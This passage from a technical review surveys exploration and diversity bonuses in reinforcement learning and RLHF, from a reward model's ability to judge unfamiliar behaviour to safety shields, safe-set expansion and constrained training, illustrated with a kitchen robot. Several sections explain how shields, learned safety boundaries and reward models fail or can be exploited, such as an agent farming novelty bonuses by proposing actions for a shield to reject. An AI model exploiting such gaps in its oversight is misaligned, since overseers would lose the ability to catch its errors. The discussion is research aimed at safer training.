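The case for diversity starts from the fact that overseers can't check how a reward model scores a method until the robot has used it. If the reward model overrates gathering up the tablecloth, someone outside the training loop has to catch the mistake. But a robot that always carries plates by hand gives its overseers thousands of chances to check the reward model on that method and none to check it on any other. The error about the tablecloth may first show up in someone's home, when a chair blocks the way to the sink and the robot has to do something it seldom did in training.

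People who argue this way can accept that evaluators make more errors on unfamiliar behaviour. They would rather find those errors during training, when correcting one takes a few labels, than after deployment, when one can lead to broken plates or worse. An evaluator's tested range also can't expand to include new behaviour until some agent has produced it.

A rough calculation shows what the overseers gain and what they pay for it. Suppose the developers have the budget for people to judge 1,000 clips of the robot. As with the count bonus, uncertainty about a method shrinks as 1/√n, where n is now the number of clips judged. Taking the uncertainty from a single clip as 1, and using the robot's original habits of 90, 9 and 1 per cent:

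| | By hand | Along the counter | Tablecloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips from the original robot | 900 | 90 | 10 |
| Uncertainty | 0.033 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
| Clips if the robot tries all three equally | 333 | 333 | 333 |
| Uncertainty | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.055 |

Equal exploration cuts the overseers' uncertainty about the tablecloth to about a sixth, but leaves them less certain about carrying by hand. Their average uncertainty is slightly higher if the finished robot keeps its old habits (0.055 instead of 0.043), but much lower if it ends up using the three methods equally (0.055 instead of 0.152). So diversity in the labelled data helps mainly when behaviour is likely to change later, through more training or new surroundings.

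Some developers apply the same idea to testing by rewarding one model for finding new prompts that make a chatbot misbehave. The research below concerns training, where the evaluator also learns from the new behaviour.

### Exploring before and during human feedback

An untrained robot moves its joints more or less at random. If a person watches two clips of it twitching on the floor and has to choose the better attempt at walking, the answer is worth little. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, dealt with this by letting the robot explore before anyone judged it. For the first 10,000 time steps their simulated robots had no task and earned only a novelty bonus,

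log ‖s − s_k‖

where s is the current state and s_k is its k-th nearest neighbour among the states the robot has already visited. A state far from all the others pays well. Only then did a teacher start comparing pairs of short clips, from which the researchers trained a reward model. Each time they updated the reward model, they also used it to rescore everything the robot had ever done, so that a correction applied to old behaviour too.

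For most tests, the teacher was a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 comparisons, the robots did as well on three running and walking tasks as robots trained directly on the true reward. An earlier method, given up to 2,100 comparisons, did worse than its counterpart trained on the true reward. On a four-legged walking task, the robot learned faster and ended up walking better with the exploration phase than without it, which the researchers attribute to the teacher seeing more varied behaviour.

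In a second set of tests, Lee and colleagues acted as the human teachers. A two-legged walker trained on a hand-written reward had learned to get the maximum score using only one leg. A new walker trained with 200 human comparisons used both. This result mostly supports human feedback over hand-written rewards. People often cite results like it as evidence for diversity, but the researchers didn't report how the walker would have done without the exploration phase.

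PEBBLE also avoids much of the danger that the opposing argument describes, because the robot stops receiving its novelty bonus before there is a reward model to exploit.

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, kept a bonus running while the robot learned the task. Their method, RUNE, trains three reward models from different random starting points and pays the robot

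mean score + λ_t · standard deviation of the three scores

The standard deviation is large where the reward models' predictions differ, which tends to be where the teacher has made few comparisons. Unlike the usual novelty bonuses, this one depends on how familiar a behaviour is to the evaluator. If the three models predict different rewards for using the tablecloth, the robot uses it more, the teacher sees more clips of it, the predictions converge and the bonus disappears.

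The pressure was also mild. Scores ran from −1 to 1 and the weight λ_t started at 0.05 and decayed from there, so the bonus could never exceed about 0.06 per step. Even so, robot arms in simulation usually succeeded more often when the teacher's budget was small:

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE alone | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a door | 500 | 80% | 100% |
| Close a window | 500 | 86% | 99% |
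| Open a door | 2,000 | 90% | 100% |
| Unlock a door | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |

These are averages over five runs, and the door-unlocking results varied so much between runs that the gain could easily be chance. Ordinary novelty bonuses also helped, though less than RUNE did.

Liang and colleagues' most interesting measurement for oversight compared the reward models themselves with the true reward on the door-opening task, using states that a randomly acting robot had reached. The reward models trained with RUNE came closer to the true reward, and did so sooner. This is direct evidence that exploration can improve an evaluator as well as an agent. However, it comes from small simulated tasks with a teacher that never made a mistake, whereas human overseers do make mistakes, perhaps especially about things they have never seen before. Agreement among the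 three models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they learned from the same comparisons and can share an error.

### Optimism in language-model training

A language model has far more possible answers than a robot arm has movements, so gaps in the data matter more. If nobody has compared an excellent but unusual answer with an ordinary one, the reward model's score for it is a guess. And if the model being trained hardly ever produces that answer, collecting more comparisons in the same way won't help. The usual remedy in reinforcement learning is optimism, which means treating an uncertain option as being as good as the evidence allows and trying it to find out how good it is.

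Several groups built optimism into the training of the reward model. At each round, they fit the reward model r by minimising

comparison loss − κ · max over π of { E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }

The comparison loss fits the scores to the human choices. The second term, with weight κ, favours reward models under which some policy could do very well. This is meant to raise the scores of answers nobody has tried. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) proves that the second term has no effect on the resulting policy when the ordinary KL penalty is used.

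The reason is simple once the maximum is written out. It equals

β · log E[exp(r/β)]

with the average taken over the reference policy's answers. Adding 10 to the score of every answer raises this quantity by 10. It leaves the comparison loss alone, because that loss depends only on differences between scores, and it leaves the policy alone for the same reason. Training can therefore satisfy the bonus by inflating all the scores equally, and the comparisons alone determine which answers score higher than others.

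With other measures of drift the bonus does the opposite of what its designers wanted. One alternative, the forward KL divergence, averages over the reference policy's answers instead of the new policy's. The bonus then reduces to

E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))], averaged over the reference policy's answers

This is a KL divergence with a minus sign, so it is never positive and reaches its highest value, zero, when the two policies are identical. Maximizing it therefore pulls the model back to where it started, even though the term was meant to encourage exploration. Li, Oh and Li add that earlier methods often worked anyway, because in practice they used approximations that the proof does not cover.

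Their General Exploratory Bonus cancels the pull. Its simplest form subtracts the average probability that the new policy gives to the reference policy's answers. In the kitchen, each extra point of probability on a method increases the amount subtracted in proportion to how often the original robot used that method: 0.9 for carrying by hand, 0.09 for the counter and 0.01 for the tablecloth. This moves the robot away from its old habits. The opposing argument warns about that movement, but it is the goal here because, in the theory, people compare the new answers in every round and the reward model learns from their choices before the next round.

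In the experiments, two language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters went through three rounds of training. With the KL penalty, one of them won 73.1 per cent of comparisons against its starting version without the bonus, and between 74.3 and 75.0 per cent with it, depending on the form of the bonus. On a separate benchmark with GPT-4 as judge, two forms helped and one did slightly worse than no bonus. The gains were clearer in mathematics. After training on 12,000 problems chosen because the starting model had failed to solve them in two attempts, the model solved between 61.9 and 62.8 per cent of test problems in at least one of 16 attempts with the bonus, against 56.9 per cent without it. A program checked these answers, so an error in a reward model could not have inflated the result.

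Not everyone agrees that language models need such a bonus. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), as its title suggests, proves guarantees for a method that simply trusts the current estimates. In its theorem for a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons required grows in proportion to a coverage coefficient, which measures how well the data cover the reference policy's own answers. Data about exotic answers are unnecessary because the KL penalty keeps the best policy fairly close to the reference policy. But the bound also contains the factor

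6η · exp(2η + 1)

where η is one divided by the weight of the KL penalty. At η = 1 this is about 120, and at η = 10 it is about 80 billion. A bound is only a guarantee and practice may be kinder, but it suggests that the case for exploration gets stronger as developers weaken the KL penalty.

### Which behaviours to compare

New behaviour does not help much if overseers compare it with the wrong thing. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) found this problem in earlier optimistic methods and built small examples to show how bad it can get.

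The first case has three actions, which could be the three ways of clearing the kitchen table. Carrying by hand has a true reward of 1, and the other two have 0. The robot starts out using all three equally, and its first two clips happen to show the counter and the tablecloth. The algorithm makes optimistic estimates of how much each method improves on a baseline, which here is mostly carrying by hand. With no data on carrying by hand, it rates one of the other methods as better by the largest margin the scale allows. The robot therefore keeps using the counter and the tablecloth, and the overseer keeps comparing them with each other, which never shows that both are worse than carrying by hand.

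Li and Yan prove that with a probability of at least 16 per cent, the policy stays far below the best one for up to

exp(r_max/β)/2

rounds, where r_max is the highest possible reward. If r_max is ten times β, that is about 11,000 rounds.

Comparing every new behaviour with the reference policy is an obvious fix, but it fails if the reference policy is poor. The new behaviour then wins nearly every time, and the overseer learns nothing about which of two good methods is better. Li and Yan instead compare a sample from the latest policy with one from the policy just before it, so that the standard of comparison improves along with the agent. They prove that the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds grows no faster than

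T^((β+1)/(β+2))

apart from factors that grow at most polynomially. With β = 1 this is T^(2/3), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The proof covers choices among a fixed list of actions with no prompt, which is a long way from a chatbot.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses a related mismatch. Many exploration bonuses depend on what the current policy would produce, but the model learns mostly from comparisons collected earlier. The paper proposes a bonus that is calculated directly from those comparisons and is larger for kinds of answer they barely cover. Like RUNE, it measures novelty against the evaluator's data. The bonus outperformed strong existing methods in tests, and developers can use it to direct diversity toward kinds of answer that people have rarely judged.

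### Hedging when the right reward is unknown

Agents explore to remove uncertainty about the reward. Sometimes it can't be removed, because users want different things or nobody can say which of several reward models is right. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* argues that diverse behaviour is then the rational response.

Uncertainty alone is not enough to make this true. Suppose someone asks a chat model for a shop that sells leather wallets, and half of all users want a cheap one while the other half want one made by hand. If the model gives a single answer, always recommending the cheap shop satisfies half the users, and so does alternating between the two shops. Hedging gains nothing. But if the model gives two answers and the user takes the better one, always recommending the cheap shop still satisfies half, while choosing a shop at random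 each time satisfies

1 − (1/2)² = 75 per cent

The method, called ROSA, trains on this second situation. It draws n answers from the model, draws a reward function R from a range of plausible ones, and maximises

E[max over i of R(yᵢ)]

so that for each plausible reward function at least one of the answers should do well.

If the plausible reward functions are equally likely and each accepts a different answer, the best policy gives those answers equal probability. If some are more likely than others, a formula gives each answer's share of the probability. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the owner of the kitchen robot wants plates carried by hand, a 9 per cent chance for the counter and a 1 per cent chance for the tablecloth. With n = 2, the best shares are about 91, 9 and 0 per cent. ROSA drops the tablecloth because the owner is so unlikely to want it, whereas a large novelty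 bonus would favour it for being rare.

This is also the paper's criticism of ordinary diversity bonuses. An entropy bonus gives every action some probability, including terrible ones. Multiplying quality by diversity ensures that a worthless answer earns nothing, but it can rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose A and B are correct answers, C is wrong, and the diversity score is the chance that a second sample differs from the first. A policy that always gives A is always correct but never diverse, so its expected reward is 0. A policy that gives A half the time and C half the time earns 0.25, despite being wrong half the time. The best policy overall still alternates between A and B, but training may at first make an accurate model less accurate. ROSA ranks the first two policies correctly, giving 0.5 to the one that is always correct and 0.375 to the one that is wrong half the time.

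In one experiment, the researchers trained a small language model on mathematics problems with a panel of eight judges, of which six, three or only one were correct. The model was not told which judges were correct. ROSA handled the bad judges better than ordinary training and two cautious methods, one that used the lowest score and one that subtracted a penalty for disagreement.

The result is encouraging, but the setup suited the method because at least one judge on the panel was always right and the main measure was whether any of several answers was correct. Somebody still has to pick out the correct one. The user can do that for a wallet, and developers can learn something about what users want from the choice. But there may be nobody able to choose between long mathematical proofs, and no second attempt for a robot that clears the table once.

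### More than one way to succeed

Diversity may also make agents easier to redirect. An overseer who dislikes the robot's route past the stove can redirect it only if it knows another route. Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, using a language model that does household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation.

They let the developer decide what kind of difference counts. For each attempt, they recorded what share of the agent's trips went to each location, such as the countertop, the dresser or the toilet. The more an attempt's list of shares differed from those of the other attempts in its group of eight, the larger its bonus. An agent can't earn this bonus by rewording its reasoning, and varying its route is a fairly harmless kind of novelty. Sampling 1,024 attempts at each setting gave these results:

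| Bonus weight λ | Task success | Difference between routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.6% | 0.086 |
| 0.1 | 92.1% | 0.094 |
| 0.3 | 90.5% | 0.132 |
| 0.5 | 90.0% | 0.136 |

The bonus made routes about 60 per cent more varied and lowered success by one or two points. Asked to put a spray bottle in a cabinet, the agent without the bonus took the same route in seven of eight attempts. With the bonus it used three routes, one of them shorter, and succeeded in all eight attempts. The choice of what to vary matters, however, because a version that rewarded variety in the types of action, such as opening or inspecting things, lowered success to 86.8 per cent.

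Fu and colleagues then chose 15 tasks that each had two separate solutions. In one test they told the agent to avoid certain locations, and in the other they closed those locations without warning. They made 240 attempts per test with each agent, using the largest bonus weight and no further training. Success rose from 77.1 to 85.4 per cent with the instruction and from 77.9 to 85.4 per cent with the closures. On the same tasks without interference, success fell slightly, from 119 of 120 attempts to 117.

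A gain of that size would matter in a real product, but each figure comes from a single training run, so another run might give a larger or smaller gain. The tasks were also the ones where knowing a second solution could help. The experiment shows that varied agents follow new instructions more reliably, which is useful to overseers. It doesn't test whether the overseers' own judgement improves, because the simulator decided whether each task was complete.

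### When nobody labels the new behaviour

The exploration methods all need someone, or something, to give new behaviour a fresh and correct label, which training often fails to provide. Li and Yan observe that most existing training from human feedback collects its comparisons once, from fixed policies, and trains the reward model on that dataset. A novelty bonus added to such a run produces the 333 clips of the tablecloth, but nobody watches them, so the reward model learns nothing from them. In that case, the agent's more diverse behaviour does not widen the range its overseers can judge.

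The experiments with the General Exploratory Bonus show how easily this condition can go unmet. The theory assumes human comparisons at every round, but Li, Oh and Li used a fixed reward model in place of people for the chat experiments. The new answers received fresh labels, and the trained model learned from them. But if the reward model scores unusual answers wrongly, training on more of its labels only reinforces the error. Using a fixed reward model is a sensible way to compare algorithms cheaply, but the results are poor evidence that exploration corrects an evaluator.

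A fixed evaluator doesn't always undermine the argument. When a program can check a mathematics answer against a known solution, it can label every new answer correctly without further human work. Interruptions in human labelling may also be tolerable. In the tests of RUNE with smaller budgets, the teacher stopped answering partway through and the robots continued training without new labels, usually with good results. Those tasks were narrow and the bonus was small and fading, so the robots had little opportunity to move far from behaviour that had already been labelled.

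Varied behaviour that nobody has labelled can still be useful later, if developers keep the recordings and have people judge a sample of them before release. Human labels are expensive, so the sample would have to favour behaviour that was rare in the reward model's training data. If the sample shows that the reward model overrates pulling the tablecloth, developers can correct the model, but the robot will already have learned from the wrong scores and will need more training. PEBBLE avoids this by having people judge the robot's exploration before it trains on the task. The robot can still pull the dishes onto the floor while exploring, which matters less in a simulator than in a real kitchen.

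## Restricting diversity to actions already shown to be safe

One way to protect the dishes while a robot explores is to let it vary its behaviour freely within a region where engineers have already established that it can't do serious harm. The robot earns its normal novelty bonus only inside this region, and usually something also stops it from leaving.

Mistakes by the evaluator matter less when the agent can choose only among actions already shown to be safe. If the kitchen robot is limited to harmless ways of clearing the table, a reward model that overrates one of them may waste some of the owner's time, but it won't lead to broken dishes. Safety then depends on whether the boundary around the allowed actions is in the right place, and people draw such boundaries in very different ways.

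### What "safe" can mean

Engineers can write the boundary by hand, with rules such as "never lift a knife above shoulder height". Anyone can read and check such rules, but they cover only the dangers someone thought of.

Designers can also learn the boundary from data. They might use a reward model trained on people's comparisons, or record an expert and require the robot to stay close to what the expert did. This can capture limits that nobody knows how to write as rules, but flaws in the data or the model can make the boundary wrong.

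Designers can also prove that a behaviour is safe. A proof needs an exact statement of what must never happen and a mathematical model of how the surroundings respond to the robot. People still write the statement by hand, so they may forget a danger. If the model is right, the proof shows that the robot's choices won't lead to a forbidden outcome later.

### Blocking actions

The simplest way to enforce a boundary is action masking, which removes forbidden actions from the robot's options before it chooses. Suppose the policy gives three movements probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the mask removes the third. The other two are rescaled to 62.5 and 37.5 per cent. A novelty bonus can change those two probabilities, but it can't make the robot choose the third movement.

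Deciding what to remove is harder, because an action is often dangerous only for what it makes unavoidable later. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use this example to motivate a mask that looks ahead, which they call a shield. They build it in four steps:

1. Engineers write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold now, next or always.
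2. They write a simplified model of the surroundings that allows for everything the surroundings might do.
3. A program treats the two as a game in which the agent picks actions and the surroundings pick the worst response. It finds every state from which the agent can keep to the rule forever.
4. While the agent runs, the shield permits an action only if every possible result is one of those states.

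Their worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and the outflow may be zero. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening it at 95 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and overflow the tank. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

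A shield can also let the agent choose freely and replace the choice if it is unsafe. Developers then have to decide whether to penalize the rejected choice or give it the reward the replacement earned. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that neither guarantees that the agent learns to avoid unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay on after training. If a novelty bonus depends on what the robot proposed instead of what it did, the robot can also collect bonuses by proposing ever stranger movements for the shield to reject.

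Shields work well with rewards for diversity because they treat the existing policy as a black box, as *Follow the STARs* (2025) notes. A shield's safety guarantee doesn't depend on how developers trained the agent, so in principle they could make the novelty bonus as large as they liked.

The shield's guarantee depends on the model of the surroundings. The shield only has to work where the model is correct, so if the surroundings do something the model rules out, the construction counts the agent as having won the game. For example, a shield built for a pipe that delivers at most 2 litres per second does not guarantee safety if the pipe delivers 5. The game for this one tank already has 602 states, and a comparable model of a kitchen with children in it would be far harder to write.

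### Extending the safe set by measurement

A fixed boundary confines the robot to the region engineers first thought was safe, while safe-set expansion enlarges that region as more actions are shown to be safe. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) describe safe Bayesian optimisation, which they credit to Sui and colleagues (2015), as a canonical approach with proven safety. They also list Turchetta and colleagues (2016) among those who studied safe exploration in sequential decision-making.

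A line of cells is enough to show the principle. Cell 0 is against a wall, and the robot can move right to cells 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each cell has a safety score, which the robot can measure only by going there, and a cell is safe if its score is at least 0. The robot doesn't know the scores in advance, but the engineers assume that the score changes by at most 1 from one cell to the next. A measured score f(i) at cell i then certifies every cell x for which

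f(i) − |x − i| ≥ 0

| Cell measured | Score | Cells certified so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 to 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 to 5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 to 5 |

The score of 3 at cell 0 means that cell 3 scores at least 0, so the robot may go there. It measures 2 there, which certifies cells 4 and 5. At cell 5 it measures 0.5. Cell 6 could then score as low as −0.5, so the robot has to stop.

An ordinary count bonus would be largest at cell 6, because the robot has never been there. If the robot receives the bonus only inside the safe set, it gets none at cell 6, but it can earn one at cells 4 and 5 as soon as the measurement at cell 3 certifies them as safe. The robot may still go to cell 6 if the task reward there is high, so it also needs a mask.

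The certificate relies on the assumption that the score changes by at most 1 per cell. If it can change by 2, the first measurement certifies only cell 1, and the robot has entered cells 2 and 3 without a valid safety guarantee. Even if the assumption is correct, the robot may be kept out of cell 6 when that cell is safe. The true score there could be anything from −0.5 to 1.5, and the robot cannot find out whether the cell is safe by measuring only within the safe set.

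The robot also has to be able to return from the cells it enters. Suppose the floor slopes from cell 4 onwards, so that a robot there rolls one cell to the right at every step. Cells 4 and 5 both have safe scores, but a robot that enters cell 4 ends up in cell 6 two steps later. The usual remedy is to keep only cells from which the robot can return, through certified cells, to somewhere it already knows. On the sloping floor this leaves cells 0 to 3. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) lists this requirement among the established approaches to safe exploration, along with allowing only actions that probably lead to states like those already observed.

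In this setting, diversity can widen the robot's future options. Wendl and colleagues explain that the best safe policy may lie outside the initial safe set, and that reaching it can require measurements in places where the robot expects little reward. A robot that followed only the task reward might never go to cell 3, and so never learn that cells 4 and 5 are safe.

### Finding many skills under a hand-written cost

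When engineers can't compute a safe set, they often add a cost for unsafe states and train the agent to keep the total cost below a limit. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) used this approach to let a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, discover many ways of walking.

Their method, URSA, keeps a catalogue of 4,096 things the robot has done, each summarised by two numbers that a neural network computes from the joint angles and body height. Unsafe states never enter the catalogue. When it is full and a new safe state arrives, URSA drops whichever entry lies closest to another one, so the catalogue spreads out over time. Every 250 steps the robot picks a target skill near one of the entries and practises it. Variety counts only inside the safe region, as on the line of cells, although URSA has no separate novelty bonus. For each skill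 z, training solves

maximise V(s, z) subject to distance from z ≤ δ and C(s, z) ≤ 0

where V is the expected total reward, mostly for moving forward, and C is the expected total cost. A state is safe if the robot's uprightness score is above 0.7, and the cost of each step is 0.7 minus that score. When the robot breaks the limit, training puts more weight on the cost and less on the reward and the skill.

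The robot learned from five hours of real movement. In simulation, its skills covered four times the range of average joint angles covered by two comparison methods. The researchers then disabled joints or whole legs and let the robot try up to eight skills to find one that still worked. It outperformed both comparison methods in five of nine simulated damage scenarios and three of five real ones, although the real results come from only two training runs.

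The safety limit still allows falls, however, because upright steps have a negative cost that can offset the cost of falling. If uprightness runs from 0 to 1, a fully upright step contributes −0.3 and a step lying flat contributes 0.7. Ignoring discounting, the robot could spend 30 per cent of its time on the floor and still meet the limit. In a separate experiment on speed and turning, Grillotti and colleagues used a cost that never drops below zero, which prevents this offsetting. With either cost, training discourages falls but does not block them as a shield would. People also had to bring the robot back whenever it left its training area.

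### Learning the boundary from preferences or demonstrations

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2023), in *Controlled Diversity with Preference*, start from a cooking robot that practises with a knife and may discover ways of injuring people among its new skills. They train a reward model on preferences, rescale its score r̂ to run from 0 to 1, and define the preferred region as all states s with

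r̂(s) ≥ β

They then look for distinct skills only in that region. The method repeats a cycle of collecting comparisons, updating the reward model, redrawing the region, assigning skills to different parts of it and exploring further. During exploration the agent earns

r̂(s) − log ρ(s) + log q(ŝ|z)

where ρ(s) is how often it visits state s and q(ŝ|z) rewards it for heading to the part of the region assigned to its current skill. The middle term is a novelty bonus, and it pays for rare states outside the preferred region too. The method therefore confines the skills that the robot ends up with, but not what it tries along the way.

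In one test, an agent moved around a walled room where the top right corner was preferred. A comparison method without preferences spread its skills over the whole room, while this method put them all in the corner. That test gave this method the true reward and assumed that the agent had already seen the whole room. Without those advantages, the agent still spent more time in high-reward states than agents trained with the alternative methods.

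The researchers also trained a simulated running robot with a preference for running backwards, and varied the threshold β. At a low threshold, the skills covered only short distances, while at a high one they went further but were more alike. Speeds varied most at β = 0.5. So a stricter boundary doesn't necessarily leave more usable variety, and developers have to tune the threshold.

A program with access to the true reward supplied all the preferences, and neither environment contained anything dangerous. The experiments show that a learned boundary can direct diversity towards what people want, but they did not test whether it would keep a robot from hurting someone with a knife. For that, the reward model would have to be right about behaviour that nobody wants the robot to try even once.

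An expert's recordings avoid some of that difficulty, since the robot can learn what to do without trying the alternatives. Vlastelica, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Diversity Maximization Under Imitation Constraints*, make skills as distinguishable as possible, much as DIAYN does, subject to a limit for each skill z:

KL(d_z ‖ d_E) ≤ ε

Here d_z is the share of time the skill spends in each state, and d_E is the same share for the expert. Training uses only recorded data, so the robot doesn't break anything while it learns. Developers use a similar limit to keep a language model near its reward model's data.

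Raising ε from 0 to 4 made the skills of Solo12, a four-legged robot, more distinct. The robot walked at different body heights while keeping a forward speed comparable to the expert's, and policies trained on simulated data worked on the real machine. How much performance a robot loses as its skills become more diverse depends on its body. A simulated four-legged robot could perform several skills almost as well as the expert, while a two-legged walker lost much of its performance with only a small increase in diversity, probably because few ways of walking on two legs are stable.

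In another experiment, the expert data included going round a box on either side and climbing over it. The box was always 0.2 metres high. A single policy trained to imitate this data tended to climb, and got stuck in front of boxes 0.3 metres or higher. One of the diverse skills always went round to the left and reached the target. Not all the skills were this robust, so someone still had to choose among them.

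Vlastelica and colleagues use the KL limit to keep skills useful, but on its own it would be a poor safety limit. In the kitchen example, with each dinner treated as one event, the original robot pulls the tablecloth 1 per cent of the time. A limit of ε = 1 allows a skill that pulls it about 36 per cent of the time, and ε = 4 allows more than 90 per cent. The limit completely rules out only what the expert never did. If the recordings include a rare mistake, a skill can specialise in that mistake and stay within the limit.

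### Guarantees that hold during training

Two methods from 2026 come with proofs that the agent stays within its safety limits throughout learning. Both proofs require a safe starting point and some knowledge of how quickly conditions can become unsafe.

Wendl and colleagues begin with a cautious policy that is safe but performs poorly, perhaps because it comes from a simulator that doesn't quite match reality. Their algorithm, SOOPER, also learns a model of the surroundings and keeps track of how uncertain that model is. Before each action, it adds up

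cost so far + predicted cost to come + allowance for uncertainty

where the predicted cost assumes that the cautious policy takes over after this action. If the sum is below the safety budget, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over. Suppose a car has a budget of 10 and has already incurred a cost of 4. With a predicted cost of 3 and an allowance of 2, the sum is 9 and the car proceeds. With an allowance of 4, the sum is 11 and the cautious policy steers.

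The agent plans inside its learned model, where it earns a bonus in proportion to the same uncertainty. An unfamiliar action is therefore more attractive in planning but less likely to pass the safety check, so the agent can seek new information while the check limits its exploration. In planning, an episode ends wherever the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would go on to earn. This gives the agent a reason to find better routes that don't trigger a takeover.

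The theorem keeps the expected total cost within budget in every episode, with a probability chosen in advance. Its assumptions are demanding:

- Random disturbances follow a bell curve.
- The engineers know how fast the motion, reward and cost can change from one state to a nearby one, and how complex the motion can be.
- The model's stated uncertainty covers the truth.
- The cautious policy respects the budget under every model that is plausible at the start, and from any state it costs no more than the best permitted policy would.

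In practice, the researchers used an ensemble of neural networks and took disagreement among them as the uncertainty, which the proof doesn't cover.

SOOPER stayed within its limits on all five simulated control tasks in the main comparison, and did at least as well as any other method that stayed within them. The researchers then trained a real remote-controlled car, steering 60 times per second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car stayed within the limit throughout training and finished with about twice the reward of the cautious policy.

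The limit applies to an average over many possible runs, so a car could hit a tyre in some of them and still meet the limit. That is acceptable for tyres but not for pedestrians. Wendl and colleagues leave limits that hold with high probability in particular states to future work, along with learning in one continuous run without resets.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extend the idea to systems where safety, too, is a matter of human judgement. Their method finds out how to improve a language model by making small random changes to its parameters and asking people to compare the answers. People see the answers of these altered models, so the guarantee has to cover them as well. The method maximises

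V_r(θ) + η · Σ log(V_i(θ) − b_i)

where V_r is the expected helpfulness of the model with parameters θ, V_i is its expected score on the i-th harmlessness requirement, b_i is the minimum allowed and η is a small weight. The difference V_i − b_i is the safety margin. As it shrinks to zero, its logarithm falls without limit and pushes the model away from the boundary with a force of η divided by the margin. With η = 0.01, that force is 0.1 at a margin of 0.1 and 10 at a margin of 0.001. The algorithm uses a low estimate of each margin and never takes a step that could use up more than half of it.

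The proof assumes that the starting model meets every requirement with room to spare and that people's answers depend on the true scores through a known formula. It also assumes that small parameter changes have bounded effects and that, near a boundary, there is always a change that makes the model do better on every requirement it is close to breaking.

In the language-model test, Chen and colleagues compared their method with a standard one that corrects violations after they occur:

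| | New method | Standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps outside the safety limit | 0% | 43.5% |
| Worst safety margin | +0.025 | −0.51 |
| Final helpfulness (2.39 at the start) | 2.74 | 2.94 |

The new method stayed within the limit throughout, but its gain in helpfulness was over a third smaller than the standard method's. None of its altered models broke the limit either.

The method is a long way from practical use. The experiment trained only eight parameters, added to a frozen model with 3 billion. Each step needed hundreds of thousands of judgments, or about 157 million over a full run, all simulated. In the theory, halving the permitted shortfall from the best policy multiplies the leading term in the number of judgments by 256.

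The same model of harmlessness generated the simulated judgments and measured the results, so the test can't show what happens when judges fail to notice a new kind of harm. Their judgments would then no longer follow the assumed formula, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The limit is also an average over answers, so a model can meet it and still occasionally give a seriously harmful answer. The experiments used only a mild kind of exploration, small random parameter changes, and did not combine the guarantee with a large novelty bonus.

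### How a boundary can miss a harm

A robot can do harm with movements that are each safe on their own. Putting a knife down near the edge of the table is harmless, and so is tugging at the tablecloth to straighten it. If the robot does one after the other, the knife falls. A mask that checks single movements allows both. A shield would prevent this if its rule covered falling knives and its model included how a moving cloth affects the objects on it. If the engineers left the cloth out of the model, the shield would allow both movements too.

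Engineers can't check every combination, because a robot with 20 permitted movements has about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten. A robot that always clears the table the same way uses few of them, but one that earns bonuses for new sequences tries many more and is more likely to find a combination nobody considered.

Hand-written costs omit some hazards even when they work as intended. URSA's cost in the walking experiment covered only whether the robot was upright, so it would not penalise a robot for knocking over a vase without tilting. The reward had a similar but milder gap. Grillotti and colleagues report that it penalised sideways movement and turning too weakly, so the robot often failed to walk in a straight line. They suggest learning the safety boundary from data, which might help where the surroundings change.

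But a learned boundary is itself an evaluator with a tested range. Suppose there are 100 ways for the robot to carry a knife, of which 90 are safe. The boundary model accepts those 90, but also accepts one of the ten unsafe ways. A robot trained only on the task reward might use that unsafe way once in 1,000 dinners. A robot that spreads its behaviour evenly over everything the model accepts would use it once in 91 dinners, about 11 times as often. Limiting the bonus to actions inside the boundary doesn't prevent this, because the boundary includes the unsafe way.

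To find such mistakes, the developers need labelled examples from both sides of the boundary between safe and unsafe actions. These are easy to collect in a simulator, but unsafe examples involving knives have to be simulated or imagined.

Demonstrations can protect against dangers that people would miss when judging a machine's proposals. Cohen and colleagues argue that a person may never carry out some very dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, but may still fail to recognise the danger when a machine proposes it. A robot that does only what people do avoids such sequences without anyone having to identify them, but it also gives up most of the variety that a novelty bonus is meant to produce.

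### What an agent gives up by staying safe

Cohen and colleagues prove that some of this loss is unavoidable for asymptotically optimal agents. The strong version of asymptotic optimality requires that, in every environment a computer could simulate, the gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best obtainable from its current position shrinks to zero over time. The weak version requires only that the average gap over time shrinks to zero.

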